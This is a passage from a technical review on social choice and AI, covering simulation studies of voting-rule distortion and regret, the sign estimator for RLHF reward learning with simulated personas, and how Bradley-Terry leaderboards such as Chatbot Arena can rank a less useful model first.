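Ratings allow a more direct test. A researcher can turn people's ratings into rankings, apply a rule to them, and compare its choice with the alternative that had the highest total rating. *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) did this as part of a comparison of eleven rules. Nine were established, including plurality, Borda, Copeland and the single transferable vote. Of the other two, one chose the output with the lowest worst-case distortion for the given rankings, and the other chose the output with the lowest worst-case regret.

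Each simulated election had eight voters and ten alternatives, and the rules chose between one and four winners. The researchers ran 10,000 elections for each setting, with preferences from several sources:

- random utilities, spread evenly over all those that add up to 1;
- the Jester dataset, in which more than 50,000 people rated 150 jokes;
- rankings of 100 kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, and of 11 T-shirt designs by 30 people.

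In their plots, average distortion is roughly 1.05 to 1.25 for random utilities and 1 to 1.15 for the jokes, sushi and T-shirts. The worst-case distortion of any deterministic rule is much larger and grows with the square of the number of alternatives. With random utilities, the best of ten alternatives has over 1.5 times the utility of a randomly chosen one, so the rules avoid much of the loss from choosing at random.

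Caragiannis and colleagues also report that average regret is generally below 0.1, far less than the worst case of ½. This comparison overstates how well the rules perform, because when ten utilities add up to 1, each alternative is worth only 0.1 on average. Even choosing one winner without looking at the votes gives an average regret of about 0.06.

Borda did well at choosing a single winner but not at choosing several, while plurality and the single transferable vote did the reverse. The regret-minimising rule beat the distortion-minimising one in every experiment, even when the researchers judged the rules by distortion. It also beat all nine established rules, except when choosing a single joke. RoboVote, a group decision website that some of the researchers helped to build, uses the regret-minimising rule to choose several winners.

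A rule that minimises the worst case can still choose an alternative that does worse on average for a particular profile. In the running example, the regret-minimising rule returns A because its worst-case regret under unit-sum utilities is slightly lower than B's. When unit-sum utilities are drawn at random, however, A has an average utility of 0.37, compared with 0.44 for B.

*Optimal Social Choice Functions* used a more practical method, learning how many points to give each ranking position from a sample of people's utilities. In its tests on simulated utilities and one real dataset, the learned rules and Borda had very low expected distortion. It also cites early simulations by Bordley and Merrill in which plurality produced less welfare than other rules.

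These results favour Borda over plurality for choosing one winner, the reverse of their ranking by worst-case utilitarian distortion. But only the joke data include real ratings. For the sushi and T-shirts, the researchers drew random utilities that fitted the real rankings, so those experiments can't show how strongly people felt. The joke experiments, with eight voters choosing among ten jokes, also don't test the case that matters most for minorities, in which a few people in a large population have a great deal at stake.

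### Simulated users of a language model

Language model training adds a further loss, because a reward model must generalise from a limited number of noisy comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) measures how far the fitted reward is from the population's average utility and proposes a different loss function for training.

If each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, then the weights that RLHF fits are proportional to a weighted mean of everybody's weights. Each person's influence on that mean is proportional to the average variance of their answers, so people who choose almost at random have the most influence and people who strongly prefer one response to the other have almost none.

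The sign estimator uses only the direction of each majority, not its size. Ordinary training penalises a wrong prediction more the more confident it was, whereas the sign estimator's loss counts every wrong prediction equally. This count is hard to optimise directly, so in practice the researchers use a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training.

This works if preferences are symmetric, meaning that each person's deviation from the average utilities is matched by somebody else's equal deviation in the opposite direction. If two responses have the same average utility, the people who lean towards one exactly balance those who lean towards the other, so the choices split evenly. Raising one response's average utility while keeping the deviations fixed makes everybody more likely to choose it, which gives it a majority. In every pair, the majority therefore chooses the response with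 the higher average utility. This makes the response with the highest average utility the Condorcet winner, so Copeland and unconstrained Nash learning would select it.

Two groups of equal size are always symmetric, whatever their utilities, so the groups of 51 and 49 in the running example are nearly symmetric. A group of 5% with very strong preferences and no counterpart is not symmetric. The symmetry assumption therefore rules out the worst cases for RLHF and Nash learning, which rely on such groups.

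The experiment, which did not impose symmetry, used 200 "digital twins", personas built from real Americans' answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from a public dataset about helpfulness. Aouad and colleagues fitted a utility function to each persona and treated the mean of these functions as the ground truth. They then trained rewards on simulated choices.

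| With about 200,000 comparisons | RLHF | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between fitted and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from average utility | 12–13% | about 8% |

The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a reward to each, even though that method requires data on which answers came from the same person. The sign estimator's advantage over RLHF grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas.

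An angle of 63° would reverse 35% of pairs if responses differed equally in every direction, but only 12% were reversed. Much of the error must therefore concern features on which these responses hardly differ. Reversing a pair loses little utility if the two answers are almost equally good, so reversing 12% of pairs doesn't imply a 12% loss of utility. The study doesn't report how much utility a policy trained on either reward would lose. A single language model simulated all 200 people, so real users may disagree more, or differently.

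Some of the work covered earlier used real annotators, but none of it measured this loss for language model responses. The tests of pairwise calibrated rewards scored only predicted vote shares, and Brodkey and colleagues had real people's ratings only for coffees. Vote shares alone don't show how much each person cares, so a study would need ratings on a common scale or enough repeated comparisons from each person to estimate this.

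### Is the top model on a leaderboard the most useful one?

The same problem arises in a simpler form on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model, as RLHF fits a reward to each response. Gölz and colleagues therefore apply their results for unconstrained RLHF to the leaderboard, averaging utility over users and their prompts. For large β, the top-ranked model's average utility could be lower than another model's by a factor of about β, though by no more than order β².

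Losses can occur even when utilities aren't extreme. Suppose that on 70% of prompts, model X is worth 0.7 to the user and model Y 0.5, while on the other 30%, which are hard programming questions, X is worth 0.1 and Y 0.9. At β = 5, X wins 51.7% of all comparisons and ranks first, but its average utility is 0.52, compared with 0.62 for Y. With only two models, Copeland and maximal lotteries would also choose X, so changing the voting rule wouldn't help, but ranking the models separately on programming and other prompts would.

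Estimating how large the loss could be on a real leaderboard, or for a deployed model, requires an estimate of β. Agreement between different annotators doesn't provide one, because it mixes noise with real disagreement. Asking the same person the same question twice is better, provided they don't remember their first answer. If people repeat their choice 90% of the time on some pair, and all care about it equally, they choose their preferred response about 95% of the time. That makes β times the utility difference about 2.9. Finding β then requires knowing the utility difference on the scale from 0 to 1. If the difference is 0.5, β is about 5.8.

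The utility scale depends on which responses are included. Including gibberish as the worst response makes β large, because hardly anyone would choose it over a good answer, and the bounds become very loose. But competent models don't produce gibberish. If every available answer is worth at least 0.6 to everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss under any rule is at most a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, whatever β is.

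The distribution of pairs should be easier to learn, because the operator chooses which models to compare. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. As with RLHF, the loss can be unbounded when the two sides of a comparison aren't drawn independently. They leave open whether the site's sampling makes its ranking worse in practice, and whether Copeland or maximal lotteries would be more accurate. An operator could investigate by pairing models at random for a sample of users and asking those users to rate both answers.

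A developer applying the bounds to RLHF also needs to know the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. If the developer can run both the model that generated the data and the reference policy, they can compute the log ratio of the probabilities the two assign to any given response. But the bound depends on the largest such ratio over all possible responses, and a sample gives only a lower bound on that maximum. If human writers or another company's model supplied some of the responses, the developer may not know their probabilities at all.
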